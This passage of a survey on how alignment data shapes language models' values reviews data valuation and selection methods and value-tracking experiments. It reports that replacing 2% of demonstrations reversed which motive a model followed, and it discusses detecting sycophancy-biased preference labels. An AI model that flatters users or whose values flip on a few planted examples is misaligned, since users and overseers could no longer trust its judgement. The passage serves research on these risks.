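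The models saw the examples in their prompts and were not trained on them. The 30% therefore measures how these models interpret a user's choices, not what they would learn from alignment data. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

The examples support both readings, so it is debatable whether following the value is the correct answer. In the researchers' checks, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but they had already been told which value the user preferred, so the checks don't show what people would infer from the examples alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice from the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw rates.

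### The same ambiguity in training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) later tested the ambiguity with actual training in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, where models chose one of five ships for a trading run. They first trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and another's described dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and profit always favoured the same ship.

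Although both models trained on the same demonstrations, the first followed the charter in 90% of new cases where the two motives conflicted, while the second chose profit in 92%.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 (2%) of the demonstrations with cases where the choice of ship followed the motive opposed to the earlier documents. The first model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the second model's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%.

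Naming one of five equally likely ships takes 2.32 bits, so the choices in these 164 demonstrations amount to about 380 of the full set's 19,000 bits. Encoding these choices would take more bits under a model that assigned a higher probability to a different ship, but a score for the whole dataset still would not show that these few examples could reverse a model's behavior.

### How many bits agreement requires

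If values are numerous, conveying them all might take a great deal of communication. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, derives a minimum for $N$ agents, some human and some artificial, who must agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective assigns a number to every possible state of a task. The agents agree on an objective if, with probability above $1-\delta$, their estimates of its value differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Nayebi proves the bound for perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and states that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

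$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon).$$

The proof gives two agents a random number each and makes the objective depend on the sum. If one agent sends $t$ bits about its number, the chance of agreement is at most $2\varepsilon \cdot 2^t$. Reliable agreement therefore requires

$$t \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}.$$

The bound is about 5.5 bits per objective for agreement to within 0.01 with 90% probability. One person and one AI system would therefore need about 5,500 bits for 1,000 unrelated objectives, far less than the 260,000 bits that the labels of the Dolci preference pairs can hold. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every possible situation needs its own.

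The factor of $N^2$ is doubtful. Nayebi obtains it by adding up the communication needed for every pair of agents, but one message can serve many pairs. In the construction from the proof, a single agent could collect everyone's number and send the total back, which takes about $2N$ messages. This doubt doesn't affect the case of one person and one AI system.

The result is a lower bound for the worst case, so agreement can take much less communication when objectives overlap or the AI system can already predict the person's views. It can also take much more than the bound. Nayebi's own protocol for two agents and one objective may need a number of messages proportional to the number of task states, which is often enormous.

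The bits in this theory measure communication between agents, so they do not translate directly into training examples. The theory also requires only that the agents agree, not that they are correct, so a person who gives in to the AI system's view meets the requirement. Replacing every objective $f$ with its opposite, $1-f$, leaves the gap between the agents' estimates unchanged, so they need exactly as many bits to agree on the wrong values as on the right ones.

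### Measuring information about a named value

The natural fix is to choose a value and measure how much information the data contain about it. For candour, this means recording which response in each pair is more candid and measuring the V-information this record provides about the label.

If the more candid response wins 80% of the time, the amount of information is 0.28 bits. The amount is the same if that response loses 80% of the time, so a researcher has to report the direction too. The direction is easy to find for a named value such as candor, because the researcher only has to count how often the more candid response wins.

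Candid responses might win for another reason, such as their length. To test this, a researcher can use conditional V-information to measure what candour adds once a predictor has the surface features. Hewitt and colleagues show why scoring candour and the surface features separately and then subtracting is not enough. If length provides 0.30 bits and candour 0.28, subtracting length's score from candour's gives a negative number, even though candour may explain many of the pairs that length does not.

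This approach needs data with labelled values, and common preference datasets may contain few value differences to label. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF mostly differ in verbosity, tone or writing style, with only minor differences in the stances they express. For many pairs, an annotator would have no good basis for saying which response is more candid. People identified the intended combination of value and surface feature in the Deep Value Benchmark with 98% accuracy, but a language model had written those options specifically to express such combinations.

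Measuring conditional V-information also requires pairs in which the rival explanations favor different responses. If the more candid response is always the longer one, the conditional V-information is zero, whichever feature a model goes on to learn. If the more candid response is the longer one in 990 of 1,000 pairs, the estimate depends on the other ten. A developer could write more pairs in which the candid response is shorter, though this changes the dataset as well as the measurement.

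Even then, the result describes the labels rather than what a model learned from them. To find that out, a researcher needs test cases that force a choice between the value and its rivals. If the model gives the candid option a probability of $q$ before training and $q'$ after, the change is $\log_2(q'/q)$ bits. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 gives 0.68 bits, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 gives −1.32 bits. The sign shows whether the candid option became more or less likely, but this measure is a behavioural test expressed in bits, and it is available only after training.

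Asking a model about its values is no substitute for such cases. In the shipping experiment, replacing 2% of the demonstrations made the charter-trained model far less likely to follow the charter. But Baines and colleagues found that the versions trained with and without the replacements showed similar knowledge of the charter's clauses and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

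## Data valuation and selection in practice

Data valuation scores each training example by its effect on the trained model. This is usually measured as the change in loss or accuracy on a validation set, a small collection of examples that the developer wants the model to handle well. Unlike the information measures, these scores distinguish training examples that improve the model's performance on this set from those that worsen it. If the candid response is the right one throughout the validation set, a training pair that labels the candid response as preferred should score well, and the same pair with its label swapped should score badly.

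In data selection, a developer trains only on the examples with the best scores. In some tests, selecting examples by several well-known scores worked no better than selecting them at random. Most of the tests measured accuracy on benchmarks or the quality of chat responses, and none measured how a model chooses between conflicting values.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the validation loss would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, $L_{\text{val}}$ the validation loss and $\theta^*$ the trained weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The influence is

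$$\mathcal{I}(i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*).$$

The last factor measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into the distance the weights would move, given the resistance from the other examples. The first factor converts that movement into a change in validation loss. For a model with a single weight, suppose the gradient is −0.4 for the example and 0.6 for the validation set, and the Hessian is 2. The influence is $-0.6 \times 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 0.12$, which is positive, so the example increases the validation loss.

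The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strongly convex loss, a condition that language models do not meet. The Hessian is also very large, and would have about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$ entries for the 42-million-parameter adapters that Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They used an approximation that requires only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 preference pairs, computing the compressed gradients took 11.1 hours and computing the influence scores took another 92 seconds.

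Min and colleagues used the scores to look for biased labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and switched some labels to favour longer responses (6.56% of pairs) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). They then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B on the altered data. The length validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which a concise response won, and the sycophancy validation set contained 171 in which an objective response won.

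An altered pair had a worse influence score than an unaltered one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other scoring methods. Influence scores also found more of the altered pairs than GPT-4o did at the same false positive rate. In the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 worst-scoring pairs to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

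This is probably the closest data valuation has come to values. A developer could describe sycophancy with a set of examples, and as few as 50 were enough to detect the altered labels. But the validation examples had to resemble the training data. Using examples from another dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the detection rate to 62%. Min and colleagues measured only label detection and reward model accuracy. They did not train a language model on the corrected pairs to see whether it flattered users less.

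### Data Shapley

An example's usefulness can depend on which other examples are present, since the second of two duplicates teaches little. Data Shapley accounts for this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the validation accuracy of a model trained on a subset $S$ of the $n$ examples in a dataset $N$. The Shapley value of example $i$ is

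$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This equals the average gain in accuracy from adding the example, over every order in which the examples could arrive.

The figures in the following case come from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), but the subjects are invented. The validation questions are split equally among candour, privacy and fairness. Examples 1 and 2 each teach a model to answer all the candour and privacy questions, and example 3 teaches it to answer the fairness questions. An untrained model scores zero.

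| Order of arrival | Gain from example 1 | Gain from example 2 | Gain from example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The three Shapley values are 1/3 each and add up to 1, the accuracy of a model trained on all three examples. A developer who can use only two examples gets full accuracy from example 3 and either of the others, but only 2/3 from examples 1 and 2. Because the Shapley values are equal, they don't distinguish between these choices. If each example instead taught one subject, the values would again be 1/3 each, but every choice of two would be equally good.

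The calculation requires the accuracy of a model trained on each of the seven possible subsets. With 20 examples there would be over a million subsets, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

### When Shapley values select no better than chance

Wang, Yang and their co-authors prove that the difficulty is general. For any list of Shapley values and any two subsets of the data, there are two accuracy functions $v$ that produce those values but rank the subsets in opposite orders. In the worst case, someone who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot pick the better subset more reliably than by tossing a coin.

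The theorem allows any accuracy function, including many that no training procedure would produce. The same paper identifies cases where selecting data by Shapley value is optimal. In one, each example has a weight, and accuracy always rises with the sum of the selected examples' weights. In another, the data mixes clean and bad examples, replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, and the developer selects as many examples as there are clean ones.

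The experiments, mainly with logistic regression classifiers, fit this account. On clean datasets, the subsets with the highest Shapley values did about as well as an average random subset, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, the subsets with the highest Shapley values matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. Shapley values seem better for finding bad labels than for assembling a varied set of good examples, and a developer who wants to teach a model many values needs to do both.

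Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the failure to the use of one score for every purpose. They compute a separate Shapley value for each validation question, which takes no extra training runs. Let $s_q(M)$ be the sum of the values for question $q$ over a selected set $M$. They then look for the set that maximises

$$\sum_q -e^{-\lambda s_q(M)},$$

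where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The exponential gives diminishing returns, so a question that the selected examples already cover counts for less.

In the three-subject case, examples 1 and 2 each have a value of 1/2 for candour and 1/2 for privacy, and example 3 has a value of 1 for fairness. With one question per subject and $\lambda = 1$, examples 1 and 2 together score −1.74, while examples 1 and 3 score −1.58, so the method correctly selects examples 1 and 3.

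On ordinary classification datasets, this method beat random selection and plain Data Shapley at every subset size. The largest model tested was Llama-2-7B, on the task of predicting whether one sentence follows from another. According to Tian and colleagues, this matches the largest scale in related work on making Data Shapley efficient, but it is still far from training an assistant on hundreds of thousands of varied examples.

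### Shapley values from a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by dividing up the credit for each update of the model's weights. If $\theta_t$ are the weights before update $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the simplest version of the score for an example $z$ is

$$\phi(z) \approx \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_{\text{val}}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z),$$

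summed over the updates that used $z$. (The sign here makes helpful examples positive.) An example earns credit when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the validation example $z_{\text{val}}$, because a step that lowers one loss then lowers the other.

On GPT-2, the estimated change in loss at each update was generally within 10% of the actual change, and a version with second derivatives was within 4%. With enough memory, the simpler version adds almost nothing to training time. But it treats the examples within an update as independent, so two duplicates in the same batch both get full credit, and it therefore lacks part of what distinguished Data Shapley from simpler scores.

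Wang, Mittal and their co-authors applied the method to GPT-2's pretraining on the Pile. About 16% of the text had negative values, and removing it made training converge faster. An example's value also changed during training, which a fixed score would not capture. General text contributed most early in training, regardless of the validation set, while text related to the validation set mattered more later.

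The method has two practical limitations. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the validation data must be available before training starts, so a developer could not use the method later to find which examples had taught a value that nobody had thought to test. The original version also works only with plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses the second limitation.

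### Gradient similarity to a target set

A developer choosing data needs scores before the main training run. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate them from a short preliminary run:

1. Train an adapter on a random 5% of the candidates for four passes, and save a copy after each pass.
2. For each saved copy, calculate the update that every candidate would cause, and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
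3. Calculate and compress the gradients of a few examples of the target task.
4. Select the candidates whose updates point most nearly in the direction that lowers the loss on the target examples.

If $\theta_i$ are the weights after pass $i$, $\bar{\eta}_i$ is the average learning rate and $\Gamma$ is the update direction under Adam, the score of a candidate $z$ for a target example $z'$ is

$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar{\eta}_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z'; \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big).$$

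Cosine similarity compares the directions of the gradients and ignores their sizes. Otherwise, the method would favour short responses, which tend to have larger gradients. For a pool of 270,000 examples, computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and storing them took 17.7 gigabytes. Ranking the examples then took under a minute, so trying another target takes little extra time.

Xia and colleagues compared training on a selected 5% of the pool with training on a random 5%. Llama-2-7B scored higher with the selected data: 50.2 versus 46.5 on MMLU, 56.2 versus 52.7 on a multilingual question-answering test, and 41.5 versus 38.9 on a set of reasoning tasks. Training on the whole pool gave even better results on MMLU and the reasoning tasks. With Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the selected data usually matched or beat the whole pool.

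| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A trained model and a validation set | A gradient for every example and an approximate inverse Hessian | Considers only a small change in one example's weight |
| Data Shapley | A validation set | Many models trained on different subsets | Samples only some of the subsets |
| Single-run Data Shapley | A validation set before training starts | Little extra time, given enough memory | Treats each update as a small, nearly linear step |
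| LESS | A few target examples and a preliminary run | A gradient for every candidate at each saved copy | Adds up scores as if examples did not interact |

### Selecting instruction data at scale

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared nine approaches on pools of up to 5.8 million demonstrations. One of them, RDS+, needs no gradients. It runs the starting model on each candidate, averages the model's internal representations, and selects candidates whose averages resemble those of the target examples. In the first test, they selected 10,000 demonstrations for each of seven tasks, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection and averaged the scores.

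| Selection method | From 200,000 candidates | From 5.8 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Too expensive to run |
| Separate embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Medium perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

The last three methods use code lengths. Perplexity reflects the starting model's bits per token, and IFD divides a response's code length given the prompt by its length without the prompt. PVI takes the difference between these two lengths, but computes them with two separately trained models. All three did worse than random selection. These results don't test EDL, because a long code at the start of training may reflect noise, which EDL subtracts.

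Selection also takes computation that a developer could spend on training. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so running RDS+ on 5.8 million candidates takes about as much as training on 970,000 examples of similar length for two passes. Ivison and colleagues found that selection was the better use of this computation only when they selected roughly 326,000 examples or more. They made this comparison at scale only for RDS+, the best of the methods, so those that need more computation would presumably have done worse.

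With 326,000 examples chosen for all seven tasks at once, RDS+ averaged 50.9 and balanced random selection 47.5. Tülu 2, a human-curated mixture of the same size, scored 49.5. GTR was the only other selection method to beat balanced random selection. IFD averaged 35.7, yet it scored 57.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, higher than RDS+ (45.6) or random selection (43.2). An evaluation based on chat alone would have made IFD look like one of the best methods.

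The choice of target examples can matter as much as the method. With another pool and Llama 3.1 8B, selecting 939,000 examples with RDS+ gave an average score of 76.1, compared with 74.7 for random selection. The average fell to 67.3 when the target examples came from a different chat benchmark.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the closeness of training data to the target examples predicts results. They divided a pool into ten groups by distance from the target, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group, and repeated this for five tasks. With LESS, closer groups consistently gave a lower loss on the target examples, while RDS+ and an embedding model showed no such pattern. But among the closest groups, the embedding model's selection gave better task performance than LESS's on four of the five tasks,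 despite a much higher loss.

They also varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. Random selection usually did worse at the small sizes but often caught up at the larger ones. LESS did best on three of the five tasks with one pool, but RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat it with demonstrations from the Dolci collection. In some settings, fine-tuning on even the best selection did not improve the model.

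Selection based on representations is still improving. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) selected subsets of 70,000 and 100,000 examples from 2 million to train Ling-mini-2.0. Averaged over four benchmarks, its best method beat RDS+ by about 1.4 points with the smaller subset and 1.5 with the larger. It also beat training on all the data, by about 0.7 and 0.6 points respectively.

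### Reward margins and curated preference datasets

A common score for preference data is the reward margin, the difference $r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$ between the rewards a separate model gives to the chosen and rejected responses. Removing pairs with negative margins amounts to PVI filtering with an outside reward model as the predictor, so it can also remove minority judgements.

*When Data is the Algorithm* used reward margins, along with other ratings, to build a new dataset from five open ones. It first trained two models with DPO on each dataset under the same settings and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, mathematics and code.

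| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (after supervised fine-tuning) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix (the new dataset) | 56.0 | 62.1 |

HelpSteer's margins cluster around zero, so its chosen and rejected responses are often about equally good. This may explain why it improved the models so little.

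The first version of the new dataset kept a pair only if a language model rated the prompt good or excellent, the reward model preferred the chosen response, and that response's reward was high enough. These filters left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO. The average was 54.2 for Llama and 60.5 for Qwen, only slightly better than with TuluDPO.

Because the models were still weak at code and following instructions, the researchers added back 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code and 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning. These pairs raised the averages by another 1.9 and 1.6 points, a larger gain than filtering had produced over TuluDPO. Restoring the balance of subjects seems to have mattered more than removing doubtful labels.

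UltraMix also gave the highest average score for six other models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. However, the same benchmarks were used to choose the additions and evaluate the result, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. The main comparisons also lack a random subset of equal size.

### Pairs too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that a preference pair can be correctly labelled and still be harmful to train on. To measure each pair's difficulty, they split the data randomly in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and calculated the DPO loss of each pair in the other. They then swapped the halves, did the same for two more random splits and averaged each pair's losses. The six half-size runs used as much compute as three full ones, in addition to the final training.

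This loss is the code length of the label under the DPO-trained model. If that model serves as the predictor, keeping the easiest pairs therefore means keeping those with the highest PVI. In the PVI experiments on UltraFeedback, the lowest-scoring fifth of the pairs likewise gave the worst results.

Gao and colleagues trained on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, about 30,000 pairs, in order of difficulty. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B won 28.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with a published 12.5% for ordinary DPO, and Llama-3-8B won 25.3%, compared with 15.5%. In their own runs with four models, including the difficult pairs lowered win rates by 9.4% overall. They acknowledge that their method tends to produce longer responses. On a version of the benchmark that corrects for length, the gains were smaller, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama.

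To test whether difficult pairs were simply mislabelled, the labels were swapped on the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset with about 7,000 pairs. Performance still fell when training reached these pairs, so it is unlikely that most of them were mislabelled. A large minority could have been, because swapping every label would also have made the correct ones wrong.

The threshold changed with model size. On the 7,000-pair dataset, the best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 and 81% for the 14-billion-parameter version. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, and a reward model judged the responses. Largely the same pairs were difficult for different models, with 300 test pairs becoming learnable in a similar order across 40 runs with four models. Difficulty may therefore be mostly a property of the data, while how much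 of the data helps depends on the model.

Filtering by difficulty could remove the pairs that matter most for values. Suppose the preferred answer is tactful in most of a dataset, but candid in the few pairs where tact would mislead someone about a medical risk. A model trained on half the data would probably favour the tactful answer in those pairs too, so their loss would be high and the filter would remove them among the first. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, 2% of the demonstrations were enough to reverse which motive a model followed. Gao and colleagues did not examine which values their filter removed.

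### What the selection studies measured

Of the ten studies that tested valuation or selection, two used chat benchmarks. Ivison and colleagues used chat as one of seven tasks, while Gao and colleagues used only chat benchmarks and a reward model's scores. The other eight measured validation loss, the detection of wrong labels, or accuracy on benchmarks and classification tasks. TruthfulQA, which two studies used, came closest to testing values. It checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. LESS beat random selection on it, and Llama scored 63.3 with UltraMix, compared with 56.8 with TuluDPO. But TruthfulQA doesn't make a model choose between truth and something else it might value, such as sparing someone's feelings.

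Nobody appears to have scored the same alignment data with both one of these valuation methods and V-information, EDL or epiplexity, so it is unknown whether the two approaches would select the same examples. The tests of PVI filtering and epiplexity-based selection used other baselines.

A developer could apply LESS or influence functions to values more directly by using choices between values as the target examples. Each would present a conflict between candour and tact, with the candid response marked correct. The scores would then identify the training examples that make candid responses more probable. But in the experiments by Nayak and colleagues, data that lowered the loss on target examples did not reliably improve performance on the task, so the selected examples might not make the model choose candour more often.

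## Experiments that track changes in a model's values

The most direct way to find out whether a dataset teaches a value is to train a model on it and test the model's choices before, during and after training. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Few of them varied only one factor at a time, but in most of their experiments the content of the data mattered more than the amount.

### Demonstrations set the first stances

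Bhatia and colleagues followed four pretrained models through post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They drew their 550 test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote about values and opinions. GPT-4o judged the stance of every response. As a check, two of the researchers read 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 responses.

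One experiment compared two sets of demonstrations. WildChat has about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca has about 47,000 synthetic ones. On immigration, WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's average probability of a neutral response by 0.38, and the model came close to its peak neutrality after 9% of the training steps. Alpaca raised neutrality by 0.01 and increased support instead.

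Both changes matched the training data. Of the examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a side and 38% were balanced discussions. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to give opinions, and models trained on those replies learned to do the same.

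Nobody built either dataset to teach a view on immigration. WildChat is more than five times as large as the other dataset, which may help explain the size of its effect, but that difference can't explain why one dataset made the model neutral and the other supportive.

### Preference training on common datasets

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models on 60,908 preference pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. They used three algorithms. PPO is a form of the older reinforcement-learning method, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The second was DPO. The third, SimPO, has no reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

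$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response should win.

The models mostly kept the stances they had learned from the demonstrations. Bhatia and colleagues describe the change as minimal, which fits some of their figures but not all. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of supporting climate action rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The rise with SimPO is larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that the paper attributes to Alpaca.

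### The value gap

Their explanation for the small changes is that the two responses in a typical pair express nearly the same values. To measure this, they compared GPT-4o's stance probabilities for the two responses. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ list the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition for the chosen and rejected responses, the value gap is the distance between them:

$$\text{gap} = \lVert s_w - s_l \rVert.$$

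If the chosen response has probabilities (0.9, 0.1, 0) and the rejected one has (0, 0.1, 0.9), the gap is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. If both have (0.8, 0.2, 0), the gap is zero, even if they differ greatly in length or tone. Most pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a small gap.

A value gap and V-information measure different things, so either can be large when the other is zero. Suppose the longer response always wins and both responses take the same stance. Each label then has 1 bit of V-information, but the value gap is zero. If the responses take opposite stances but someone chose the labels by tossing a coin, the gap is large and the V-information is zero.

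The gap shares one weakness with the bit counts. It is a distance, so swapping the chosen and rejected responses doesn't change it. The average of $s_w - s_l$ over a dataset would be more informative, since it reverses when the labels are swapped and is close to zero when they are random.

The result also depends on which values the researcher looks for. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare the responses in 334,610 preference pairs on 66 values, and 82% of the pairs differed clearly on at least one. For UltraFeedback the figure was 93%. These figures don't necessarily contradict the findings of Bhatia and colleagues, who looked at stances on topics such as abortion. The 66 values include avoiding unnecessary padding and giving caveats in proportion to the risk, so Liu and colleagues treat verbosity as close to a value, while Bhatia and colleagues treat it as a surface feature.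 Some of the clear differences may also be errors by the judge, since it had 66 chances to find one in each pair.

### Pairs with opposite stances

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a wide gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, drawn from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one response in favour of a given position and one against. They trained one set of models with the supportive response labelled as chosen and another set with the labels reversed.

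The table shows the change in the probability of whichever stance was labeled as preferred, averaged over the 11 topics. All the models had first been trained on WildChat.

| Algorithm | Llama-3-3B, support preferred | Llama-3-3B, opposition preferred | Qwen-3-4B, support preferred | Qwen-3-4B, opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
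| SimPO | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

With DPO, preference training clearly can change a model's stances. The reversed labels are also a real case of the swapped datasets discussed earlier.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance that the demonstrations had already made likely, but moves the model only part of the way towards one they had made unlikely. The Qwen figures fit this conclusion well, but the Llama figures don't. Llama's average change was slightly larger towards opposition, though opposition also started lower and had more room to rise.

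They also conclude that PPO mostly preserves what the demonstrations taught, but that seems to depend on the demonstrations. When Llama-3-3B was trained first on Alpaca, PPO raised the probability of opposition by an average of 0.36, more than DPO's 0.27. These figures may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same changes for the Alpaca-trained Qwen model, and at least one of the two sets must be a mistake.

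Some of the difference between algorithms may come from their training settings. Following common practice for each method, Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate for DPO 20 times that for PPO and SimPO. They varied the penalty in PPO, $\beta$ in DPO and the margin in SimPO, but these tests don't show how the three methods would compare at equal learning rates.

The amount of data probably doesn't explain the effect of the new pairs, because there were fewer than a sixth as many of them as in UltraFeedback. But the new dataset also had a wide value gap between responses, and all of its prompts concerned the topics in the test. Training on the original responses to the same 9,453 prompts would have separated the effects of these two differences.

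### Training on one value at a time

Liu and colleagues asked more broadly how training a model on one value changes its commitment to others. They began with 211 behaviours that other researchers had extracted from Claude's constitution. They kept 66 that a judge could recognise in a single exchange and whose opposite a language model would write. The second condition excluded the most serious rules, such as refusing to help with weapons of mass destruction, because models would not produce examples of breaking them.

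They trained each value in two ways:

- For demonstrations, a language model wrote 5,000 prompts relevant to the value and responded to them with instructions to put that value first.
- For preferences, they searched six existing datasets for pairs in which one response followed the value clearly better than the other. They found enough for 49 of the values, with 4,000 pairs each, and no pair served more than one value.

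They did this with four pretrained Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. The test used 11,188 of their value-conflict scenarios.

Training closed an average of 26% to 42% of the remaining gap on the target value, depending on the model and method. It also affected other values. In Qwen-3-8B with preference training, the average score was 0.33 on the target value, and the average size of the change on the other values was 0.18. In the most extreme case, the model lost 79% of its earlier adherence to another value. Every value had the same number of pairs in the same format, so the amount and format of the data can't explain why training on some values affected others and training on some did not.

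Different models trained by the same method showed surprisingly similar patterns of transfer, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The correlations between demonstration and preference training were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within the same model. The type of training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between Olmo and Qwen. However, other differences confound the comparison. A language model wrote the demonstrations for the experiment, while the preference pairs came from older datasets, and the preference runs began from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

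By contrast, the behavioural rates of compressed updates varied a great deal between starting models. The starting model may affect the size of the update a dataset requires more than it affects which values the dataset changes.

### Persona vectors

If transfer follows a stable pattern, it may be possible to predict it before training. One approach uses persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025. While a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A persona vector is a direction among these activations that corresponds to a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method, which needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language:

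1. A language model turns the description into instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both sets of instructions.
3. The researcher averages the activations for each set of answers and subtracts one average from the other.

If $h(x, y)$ is the model's average activation over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the persona vector is

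$$v = \mathbb{E}[h(x, y^{+})] - \mathbb{E}[h(x, y^{-})],$$

where $y^{+}$ shows the trait and $y^{-}$ shows the opposite. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

The same vector can score a training set. The researcher measures how far each training response lies along $v$, then subtracts the figure for the model's own response $\hat{y}$ to the same prompt:

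$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(h(x, y) - h(x, \hat{y})\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\right].$$

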